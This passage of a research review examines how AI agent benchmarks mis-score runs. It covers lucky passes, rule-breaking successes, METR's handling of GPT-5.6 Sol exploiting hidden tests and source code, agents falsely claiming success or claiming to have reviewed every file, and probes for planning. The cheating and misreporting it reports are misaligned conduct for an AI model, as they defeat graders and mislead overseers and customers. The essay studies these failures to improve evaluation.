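Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Illinois audited coding agents with a program called *AgentLens*. Eight language models, all using the OpenHands harness, attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. A fix counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. The audit covers 1,815 runs of 47 tasks, about five per model on each task, and 1,136 of the runs passed.

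The program first labels every action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping). The label depends on what the agent has already done. For example, opening a file counts as exploration before any edit, but as verification if the agent has just edited that file.

It then merges five passing runs of the same task into a reference graph. Runs that begin with equivalent actions share a path until they diverge, so the graph can hold several good ways to fix one bug. Two actions can count as equivalent if, for instance, they read overlapping parts of the same file. The reference graph never includes the run being scored.

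Next, the program gives the run a score out of 100. Up to 65 points reward resemblance to the reference, both in the actions and in the order of the stages. Another 25 reward coherence, and every passing run gets 10 points for having passed. The formula for coherence is

forward / (forward + backward) × (1 − retries / moves)

A forward move takes the agent to a later stage, such as from exploring to editing, and a backward move takes it to an earlier one. If an agent moves forward six times and backward twice, and four of its twelve moves are blind retries, its coherence is 6/8 × 8/12 = 0.5. Going back to read the code after a failed test lowers the score, though a good programmer would often do the same.

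Passing runs that score at least 70 are "ideal", those below 47 are "lucky", and the rest are "solid". The cut-off of 47 comes from a pilot on 278 other runs, in which a threshold of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones. But the pilot's score had different components and included no points for passing. The cut-off therefore isn't based on evidence about which successes were accidental, and a slightly higher or lower one would have been just as defensible.

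### The lucky passes

By this standard, 229 of the 1,136 passing runs were ideal, 785 were solid and 122, or 10.7%, were lucky. The share varied greatly between models:

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passing runs | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
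| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

Every model changes rank, and GPT-4o rises five places. It succeeds in only about a third of its runs, but it works in an orderly way when it does. The quality ranking is the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, so GPT-4o probably didn't rise because it passed only easy tasks, on which any agent can work neatly.

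The program sorts the lucky passes into five types:

| Type | Number | What the label means |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent retried or went in circles until something worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | The agent apparently fixed part of the problem, and the tests didn't cover the rest |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick fix and never tested it |
| Valid alternative | 15 | The agent took a legitimate route that the reference lacks |
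| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent searched at great length without focus |

Few of these types are clearly luck in the sense relevant to Sosa's aptness, which requires success to come from skill. An agent that goes straight to the faulty line, corrects it and skips the tests is careless, but its fix may still be skillful. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 passes of this type. In one case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 made the right one-line change at its sixth step, saw the tests pass at step 43 and then kept reading files until step 100. The run was very wasteful, using 2.6 million tokens, but the correct edit had fixed the bug.

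Without the 15 valid alternatives, the lucky share falls to 9.4%, and the models' ranking by lucky share stays the same. The 42 brute-force passes, which come closest to luck, make up only 3.7% of all passes, and even some of these may not have been lucky. In one such run, GPT-5.2-Codex began in the wrong folder but then found the right file, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, fixed it with a single edit and tested the result.

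### What people checked

Five software engineers and two language models labeled a sample of 200 actions by purpose. They reached a consensus on 192, and the program gave the same label to about 94% of those. This is good evidence for only the first step of the method. The program assigns the quality tiers and the five types automatically, so there is no evidence that an engineer who read the 122 runs would call them lucky. The label "incomplete fix" also relies on how little a run overlaps with the reference. Someone would have to read the fix or write a stricter test to find out whether it was incomplete.

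The result depends somewhat on which runs go into the reference. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs using only other models' passing runs, the lucky share was 8.3%. Removing all lucky passes from these new graphs raised it to 9.2%. The ranking of models changed little. Both checks kept the cut-off at 47, so they don't show how much the result depends on it.

One task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. In two of its passing runs, the agent apparently never edited the program's source code. GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching. Even a lucky fix requires changing the program, so probably either the tests accepted a program that still had the bug or an edit is missing from the log.

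### Successes that broke the rules

A comparison with other agents' runs can show that a run is unusual, but not that the agent did anything wrong. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use a firmer standard for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, makes four consistency checks:

- whether what the agent told the customer matches the data it looked up;
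- whether what it said about the domain rules matches the rules;
- whether its actions followed the rules;
- whether it did what it said it had done.

Two other checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. A success that fails any of the six checks is called a "corrupt success" and no longer counts. Each model attempted every task four times, and GPT-5 judged the transcripts.

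| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes with a violation | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
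| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the usual measure but lower once violations are counted. The choice of measure still makes a large difference after an audit. GPT-5 completed 87% of the retail tasks without a violation in at least one of four runs, but only 24% in all four.

GPT-5's violations also seem to cluster on certain tasks. If each of its retail successes had an independent 27% chance of containing a violation, its pass^4 would have fallen from 58% to about 17%, rather than the actual 24%. A shop could therefore gain a fair amount by finding those tasks and giving them to people.

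Some of the violations are serious. One airline customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, and then transferred her to a human agent with a note that called her a Gold member. The run passed because the database hadn't changed. Kimi told another customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the airline's data said 11 p.m., and Mistral charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to pay $69. Others are much milder, such as saying that basic economy tickets can't be changed without mentioning an exception for cabin upgrades. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing rule treats serious and mild violations alike, and suggest weighting violations by risk.

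### GPT-5 as judge and contestant

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, and it found fewer violations in its own runs than in those of the other two. It may have been the most careful agent, or it may have missed its own mistakes, since a model that misunderstands a rule while serving a customer could easily misunderstand it again while judging the transcript.

The human checks can't rule this out, because they cover only violations that GPT-5 flagged. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes in which GPT-5 had found a violation and confirmed 124 of them. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's own violation rate on the airline tasks only from 27% to 25%. A separate check covered 150 of the judge's findings. But nobody measured how many violations GPT-5 missed, which would require people to read a sample of the runs it had cleared. A second judge from another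 company would also help. The problem is less serious for the comparison between Kimi and Mistral, because there GPT-5 was not judging its own runs.

### Successes that the benchmark caused

One of GPT-5's airline runs passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation too soon. She asked to cancel a ticket, which the rules didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new booking for $186. She accepted, but the simulator put its end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking. The grader checked that the database was unchanged and recorded a success.

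If the conversation had continued, GPT-5 would presumably have made the booking, which the rules allowed, and the grader would have failed it for changing the database. The judge also treated the missing booking as a violation, although the simulator had caused it. GPT-5 had committed a real violation earlier in the run, when it tried to transfer the customer to a human agent after she had refused. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in another run, where the customer had confirmed a $771 booking.

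### One model with three time horizons

A tester who finds that an agent broke the rules still has to decide how to score the run. METR, an organization that tests AI models, faced this decision when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to obtain information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and its estimate depended heavily on how it counted those runs:

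| Cheating runs count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the tester scores runs in which it cheats. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and six runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all ten runs, the three rules give 0%, no data and 100%. When METR discarded cheating runs, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

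The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the test are meant to take 16 hours or more, so rescoring a few runs can change the estimate substantially. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview.

Counting cheating as success measures how well a model can satisfy the grader by any means. Counting it as failure measures how often the model succeeds honestly when it is free to cheat, which probably understates how often it would succeed if it couldn't cheat. Discarding runs with cheating means assuming that the model would have done as well in them as in its honest attempts at the same task, which seems doubtful because a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck.

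METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. More runs under the same conditions would narrow the intervals but not show which rule to use. METR thinks the wording of its prompts may affect how often a model cheats, so repeating the test with an explicit ban on cheating, or with the loopholes closed, would probably be more informative.

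### Luck, rule-breaking and weak graders

These audits found three different faults in runs that passed, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Fault | What happened | Example | What identical repeats would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | The success depended on something the agent neither understood nor controlled | The customer who left before GPT-5 could make the booking | Usually some failures | More runs, under varied conditions |
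| Rule-breaking | The agent reached the goal by forbidden means | GPT-5.6 Sol extracting the expected answer | Often the same offense again | Check actions against the rules and close loopholes |
| Weak grader | The check accepted a bad result | Tests that accept half a fix | The same false success whenever the agent produces that result | A stricter check of the result |

The faults also differ in what they imply about capability. A lucky success is weak evidence of any ability. Succeeding by breaking the rules can take considerable skill, such as finding hidden source code, but not the skill the tester meant to measure. If a weak grader accepts half a fix, the agent hasn't completed the task, even if it worked carefully and in good faith.

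One run can have more than one of these faults. GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit the tests only because they had weaknesses, and the airline run that ended early had a grader that would have penalized a legitimate booking. Labeling all these runs "lucky" would obscure which faults need fixing.

### Do lucky passes repeat less often?

If lucky passes are flukes, an agent should repeat them less reliably than sound ones. Neither *AgentLens* nor Procedure-Aware Evaluation tests this. The question needs care because a single run has no success rate. If testers restart the same agent on the same task from the same reset, its chance of passing is the same whether its last pass was sound or lucky.

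Testers could check whether a lucky pass predicts that the agent has a low success rate on that task. The *AgentLens* data include about five runs per model on each task, so a first attempt could take one pass, note its quality, and count how many of the model's other runs on that task passed. The published averages give little sign of a strong link. Across the eight models, the lucky share of passes correlates only weakly with the pass rate, at about −0.18. Passing runs also had the same average quality on tasks that agents often failed as on easier tasks. If poor-quality passes were a sign of a low success rate, they should have been more common on the harder tasks.

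Shepherd would decide whether a success was a fluke by asking whether the route the agent took usually leads to success. Testers would have to compare runs that worked in a similar way, including failures. *AgentLens* classed 122 passes as lucky and about 306 failures as "off-track", its label for failures with low scores. So roughly 29% of the runs with poor scores passed, compared with 73% of the rest. This suggests that poor routes succeed less often. But the cut-offs for passes and failures differ slightly, the figures mix models and tasks, and the reference consists entirely of passing runs, which by itself tends to make failures look worse.

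Whether a success is repeatable probably depends on its type. Suppose an agent fixes bugs by brute force, and each edit independently has a 20% chance of working. If the agent can test up to fifteen edits, it will find a fix about 96% of the time, so its success is very repeatable. If each test takes a lot of time or money, or each mistake does damage, the agent may get only one try and succeed 20% of the time. An incomplete fix is also repeatable, because it will keep passing until someone improves the tests.

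A crude method can be more robust than a sophisticated one. *Position* describes a 2023 study by Raffin and colleagues in which a simple controller moved simulated robots by repeating a fixed rhythm, without using their sensors. It was competitive with trained policies on the usual benchmarks and kept working when the sensors became noisy, while the trained policies got much worse.

A better experiment would save a passing run partway through, such as just after the agent's first edit, and restart the agent from there twenty times. If the agent nearly always passes, the route was reliable from that point, even if it looked untidy. Testers could repeat the experiment with stricter tests or a limit on retries. To detect a difference between success rates of 80% for sound passes and 65% for lucky ones, they would need about 135 independent restarts of each kind, each from a different saved run.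 They would need more if many of the saved runs came from the same few tasks, as the lucky passes in *AgentLens* do.

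## Whether agents know that they have succeeded

Every lucky or corrupt success in those audits passed its test, but passing doesn't show whether the agent knew it had passed. An agent can also fail and report success.

| | The agent judges that it succeeded | The agent judges that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The run succeeded | Correct claim of success | Unaware success |
| The run failed | False claim of success | Admitted failure |

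The two errors cause different harms. After an unaware success, the agent may keep working and undo what it achieved, or someone may repeat the job. After a false claim, a customer may wait weeks for a refund that nobody sent. Unaware successes can happen only in successful runs and false claims only in failed runs, so their rates need different denominators. Most studies count false claims, and several include only failed runs, so they can't show how common unaware success is. Some runs fall outside the grid because they end before the agent says whether it succeeded.

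### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can also estimate its chance of success instead of answering yes or no. Its estimates are well calibrated if they match the actual success rates, so that about 70% of the runs it rates at 70% succeed. They discriminate well if successful runs get higher estimates than failed ones. Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 30:

| Agent | Estimates | Calibration error | AUROC |
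|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% for every run | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 90% for every success, 80% for every failure | 0.59 | 1 |
| Z | 60% for 40 runs, of which 24 succeed; 10% for the other 60, of which 6 succeed | 0 | 0.79 |

The calibration error is the gap between an estimate and the success rate of the runs that received it, averaged over all runs. For agent Y, it is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.59. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting as half.

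Agent X is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which results to check, because they don't distinguish its successes from its failures and no correction could make them do so. Agent Y is very overconfident, but a user who learned its habits could accept every result it rates at 90% and reject every result it rates at 80%. A simple correction would also fix Y's calibration.

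### Estimates before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and had a separate instance of the same model estimate the chance of success. Before the attempt, this second instance could read the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. It could never run the code. In one version of the final review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

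The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets:

| Model | Actual success rate | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models were overconfident at every point in the table. False confidence was much more common than false doubt. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of those for successful attempts gave a chance below 30%.

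The estimates made beforehand tended to discriminate between successes and failures better than the ordinary reviews afterwards, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a neat patch, and the patch failed. But each model had only 22 to 35 successes, and none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals for the discrimination score are 0.50 to 0.75 beforehand and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards.

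Agents' estimates of their chance of success usually fell during the attempt, but they fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, well below its true success rate, but once it had finished, it was far too optimistic.

Looking for bugs improved the models' calibration, but not always by helping them distinguish successes from failures. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so it was no better at telling them apart. Statistically rescaling its ordinary estimates reduced its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when it looked for bugs. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for failures than for successes, which is weak evidence that they detected real problems.

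These results describe how well a model can review work by another copy of itself without running anything. An agent that wrote the code and watched the tests run might know more.

### Verdicts by the agent that did the work

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, asked the acting agent itself. The agent writes code to control a simulated two-armed robot in tasks such as stacking bowls or hanging up a mug. It works from camera images and feedback from the robot. When it thinks it has finished or can't continue, it ends the run and states whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the outcome but never tells the agent the result. Nine combinations of model and harness attempted each of 25 tasks three times, with these results:

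| | Claimed success | Claimed failure | No claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 173 | 2 | 9 | 184 |
| Failed attempts | 74 | 72 | 345 | 491 |

The agents correctly claimed success in 94% of the successful attempts and wrongly reported failure in only two. An agent that always claimed success would score 100% on this measure, so the failed attempts are more revealing. The agents falsely claimed success in 15% of failed attempts, but most failed attempts ended without any claim. When an agent did give a verdict on a failed attempt, it was wrong about half the time (74 of 146). A user who relied on the agents' claims would be misled by 30% of the claims of success and 3% of the claims of failure.

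Missing claims can distort comparisons, and nearly all of them came from runs that hit a limit on tool calls or time. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed success in 13 of 38 failures (34%) with the benchmark's own harness and in 11 of 41 (27%) with Claude Code. However, it ran out of budget more often with Claude Code, and among the failures on which it gave a verdict, the rate was 48% with both harnesses. GPT-6 Astra did better, falsely claiming success in 3 of 17 such failures and correctly claiming it in 54 of its 55 successes.

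The nine successes without a claim are harder to classify. An agent might have been making one last check when the budget ran out, or it might have reached the goal without noticing and carried on. Checking the logs for how long the goal had been met when the run stopped could help separate these cases.

### False claims in customer service and on websites

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of these, 1,730 failed. A program sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, so "your refund has been processed" counted as a false claim and "I'm unable to do that" as an honest failure. It labeled 36% of the failures as false claims, 44% as honest and the rest as ambiguous. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with about 92% of them. The share of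 failures labeled as false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

False claims of success made up 45% of failures on the airline tasks and 47% on the retail tasks, but only 3% on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check whether a fix had worked. Advani suggests only as a hypothesis that this independent check reduces false claims, because the telecom tasks differ in other ways too.

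The same study includes AppWorld, where coding agents handle tasks such as payments and email and record "success" or "fail" in a database. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had written "success" in 1,425, or 76%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were much older. The figure leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing, and Advani also left out two types of agent that wrote "success" every time they finished.

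In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) made it harder for agents to see whether they had succeeded. They ran 519 tasks on ordinary copies of seven websites and again on copies with an added complication, such as a "Saved" message after nothing had been saved. A careful user could detect and work around each complication. With the complications, the success rates of six agents that read web pages as text fell by an average of 23 percentage points. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's first-attempt success rate fell by 10 points.

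In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked to return an item, received a forged confirmation and declared the run finished without checking the order. Of the altered-website runs that the six agents declared finished, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent. But four of the agents declared almost every run finished, so for them this figure is nearly the same as their overall failure rate on these runs, and their declarations are useless for telling successful runs from failed ones.

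The signal isn't always a claim of success, since an agent can also use it to give up. Yin and colleagues call a failure a "belief failure" if the agent ended the run with this signal while a required change was missing. Belief failures made up 75% of the six agents' classified failures. In most of them, the agent's final reasoning contained a word like "saved" or "submitted", so the agent probably thought it had succeeded.

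### Work that the agent never did

An agent can also make a false claim about how it worked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench to measure this. The testers ask an agent to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a payment service or a set of mathematical proofs, then compare its final report with the log of what it opened. They count a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context, a very generous standard.

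The agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In 27% it didn't mention the gap, and in 20% it acknowledged the gap. The files all fitted within the models' context windows, so a lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. Requiring agents to divide the work among subagents increased the number of complete reviews, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

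A false claim of a complete review differs from a false claim of success, because an agent could find every defect and still misreport what it had read. The false claims did accompany worse work, though. When Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

### Why one episode can't measure awareness

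One episode can show whether an agent's claim of success was true, but not whether the agent can tell success from failure. An agent that reports success every time will be right whenever it succeeds. An agent that gives an 80% chance of success and then fails may still be perfectly calibrated, because one in five such runs should fail. Measuring discrimination between success and failure takes at least one of each, and measuring it well takes many of both. Calibration also takes many runs to measure, even at a single confidence level. With 100 runs rated at 80%, the measured success rate would still have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

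Running a large set of tasks once each also doesn't show whether an agent can tell which of its attempts worked, because it might give high estimates to easy tasks and low ones to hard tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) separates recognizing success from judging difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. This requires repeated runs, and only tasks with mixed results are useful.

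Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step of tasks in simulated households, text games and an online shop. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the main reward for accurate confidence is

1 − (c − Y)²

When the true chance of success is 0.3, a model scores 0.79 on average if it predicts 0.3 and 0.43 if it predicts 0.9. In the household tasks, training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained model could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

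Position in the run can also make an agent look more aware than it is. In the recorded household runs, a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the trained model's stated confidence. Hathidara therefore also compares attempts at the same step.

Repeated runs also matter because judging a policy is different from judging an episode. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of fixing a certain bug. Before it starts, the right estimate is 30% whether or not this attempt succeeds, because the estimate is about the policy. Once the agent has made its fix and tested it, the right estimate is close to 0 or 100%, because it is now about that episode. An agent could be good at either kind of judgment and bad at the other.

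### What a report may not reveal

An agent can give a false report without having misjudged its work. In OverclaimBench, the agent already had the information it needed, because the log of opened files was in its context. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, so agents may have learned to write them regardless of what they did. The AppWorld agents that always recorded "success" are a clearer example, since their reports didn't depend on how the work had gone.

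An agent's behavior may be better evidence of what guides it than its stated confidence. If an agent reports 95% confidence but rechecks the database three times, the rechecking suggests more doubt than it reported. Testers could secretly undo an agent's last change in some runs and see whether it notices and tries again.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained simple classifiers to predict success from the internal activity of three small coding models. In all nine combinations of model and task type, the classifiers predicted success better than methods based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. For one model on database tasks, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the best of the other methods. But each model attempted each task only once, so the classifiers may partly have detected which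 tasks were easy. Even if a model's activity contains information about success, the model may not use it, and Mammen and colleagues didn't test what the models would have said about their own success.

### When awareness matters

Whether an agent knows it has succeeded matters most when its own judgment determines what happens next, such as when it decides whether to stop. In 21 of the 25 robot tasks, only the final state counted, so an agent that stacked the bowls correctly without noticing could still fail by knocking them over while trying to improve the stack.

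An agent's estimates can also help decide when to hand a task over to a person. Agent Z in the example succeeds on 30% of its tasks. If it gives the 60 tasks with low estimates to people, it will succeed on 60% of those it keeps. Agent X can't improve its record this way because all its estimates are the same. Another model can't be relied on to catch the mistakes either. In Advani's customer-service runs, the best language-model judge separated false claims of success from real successes with an AUROC of only 0.64 when the agent's closing message was removed, and 0.58 when it was included. Advani found that judges tended to take confident wording as a sign of success. A simple program trained on the wording of earlier runs reached about 0.83 on new tasks.

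An unreliable agent can also be much more useful if it knows when it has failed, because it can then repair its failures. If an agent that fixes a bug 30% of the time always knows whether it has succeeded, and can start again after each failure, it will almost certainly fix the bug within ten attempts. If it always believes it has succeeded, it will stop after the first attempt and its success rate will stay at 30%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on long tasks rarely catch their first mistake themselves and often don't recover from it.

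The gains from self-assessment have been modest so far. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents designed their own judges and retried attempts that the judges rejected. Across four sets of tasks, the judges accepted 13% to 53% of failed attempts and rejected 23% to 26% of successful ones. Retrying raised the success rate by 1.0 to 4.6 points, with the largest gain where the judges accepted the fewest failures. More accurate judges would have brought limited further gains, because many retries would still have failed. On the airline tasks, always choosing the better of two attempts would have given a success rate of 66%.

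Whether an agent knows it has succeeded matters much less when someone else checks the result. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is proved even if the agent reported that it had given up. A programmer who runs the tests on every fix can use an agent that can't tell which of its fixes work. If an attacker can see that a model has taken over a network, a safety assessor should count that run as a success whatever the model reports.

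## Experiments that look for planning inside trained agents

If an agent's reports are a poor guide to what it is doing, testers can look inside the agent instead. *Position* uses an example to show why scores alone may not be enough. Two agents each fix a bug in a developer's code. Agent A hard-codes answers for the failing cases, while Agent B works out what kind of bug it is and redesigns the algorithm. Both pass all the tests, but only B's fix is likely to work on new inputs.

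More formally, let M be the score and φ some property of a policy, such as its strategy or its robustness. M does not identify φ if there are two policies for which

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

The tester then needs another test that gives different results for the two policies. Reading the code is enough in this example, but it wouldn't distinguish the committed and uncommitted agents that made identical edits to the date function. Some researchers have therefore tried to read plans from the trained network's activity.

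Much of this work studies "model-free" agents, which learn from reward without a built-in model that predicts what the environment will do next. If planning is a form of simulation, these agents can plan only if they have learned to make such predictions during training.

### Foraging like an animal

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a simulated wilderness of 96 × 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it and has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Its food is cows, which live in scattered patches that run low as it feeds. At each step it earns up to 0.5 points, depending on how many of its four reserves (health, food, water and energy) are more than half full. Every episode takes place in a new landscape, so the agent can't memorize where the food is.

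The agent is a network with 512 recurrent units, whose activity carries over from one step to the next and serves as its memory. Its reward curves showed that it had learned to survive, but not how, so the researchers used methods from the study of animals. They traced the agent's paths and found that it first explored in loops that began and ended near its starting point, then mostly walked directly between patches it had already found. A statistical model of which patches it revisited showed that it preferred those it had visited more recently and those where it had seen more cows, eaten less and met fewer predators.

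Reward also did not fully show how behavior differed between agents and between stages of training. Early in training, agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 rounds, they abruptly began to travel farther and make more tools, a change only partly visible in the reward curves. Agents that could see only ahead finished with scores similar to those of agents that could see all around, but they often searched small areas more densely.

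To look for planning, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the agent's position from the activity of its 512 units. The formula predicted positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future better than chance. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this "a strong indicator of planning" in a later article with the same title, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. They also point out that behavior alone can hardly show whether an agent is planning, since an agent walking toward food might be planning its route, deciding from memory at each step, or following a simple rule.

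The decoding result has a similar weakness. Even if an agent has no plan, its current position and direction are enough for a decent guess about where it will be in 50 steps. The agents also spent about a quarter of their steps asleep, when they don't move. A fairer comparison would be with a formula that uses only the agent's current position, its direction and whether it is asleep.

The researchers had trained the agents to report their position relative to the start, and without this extra training, the formula did no better than chance. Agents without the training scored lower in large arenas but not in small ones, so either small arenas don't require planning or this method can't detect it there. The researchers also only read the network's activity and didn't change it, so the evidence doesn't show that the predicted positions guide the agent.

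### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read an agent's plans and changed them. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Earlier researchers had found that such agents solve more puzzles if they have extra time to compute before moving, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

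Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

To read these values, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activity as input. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for the square in question. With just 160 weights, a probe could hardly have computed a plan by itself. On 1,000 new episodes, the probes did far better than similar ones that were given the board instead of the network's activity.

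When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent often built several routes at once, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some cases, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate as it continued to compute.

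The researchers then tried to change the plans. They designed levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and others in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally it chose the short one. To change this, they added the probe's numbers for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with random ones of similar size:

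| Layer edited | Agent takes long path: probe's edit | Random edit | Box takes long route: probe's edit | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much better evidence of planning than the foraging study's, because changing the plan changed what the agent did over a whole episode. But the 200 levels of each type are only 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions, and the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is mostly examples.

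The experiment does not show whether the agent plans in Bratman's sense, because the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step. An agent that made a new plan before each move would also have taken the long route. The researchers could test for stability by stopping the edits halfway, while both routes were still open, and counting how often the agent kept to the long one.

### When score and probe disagree

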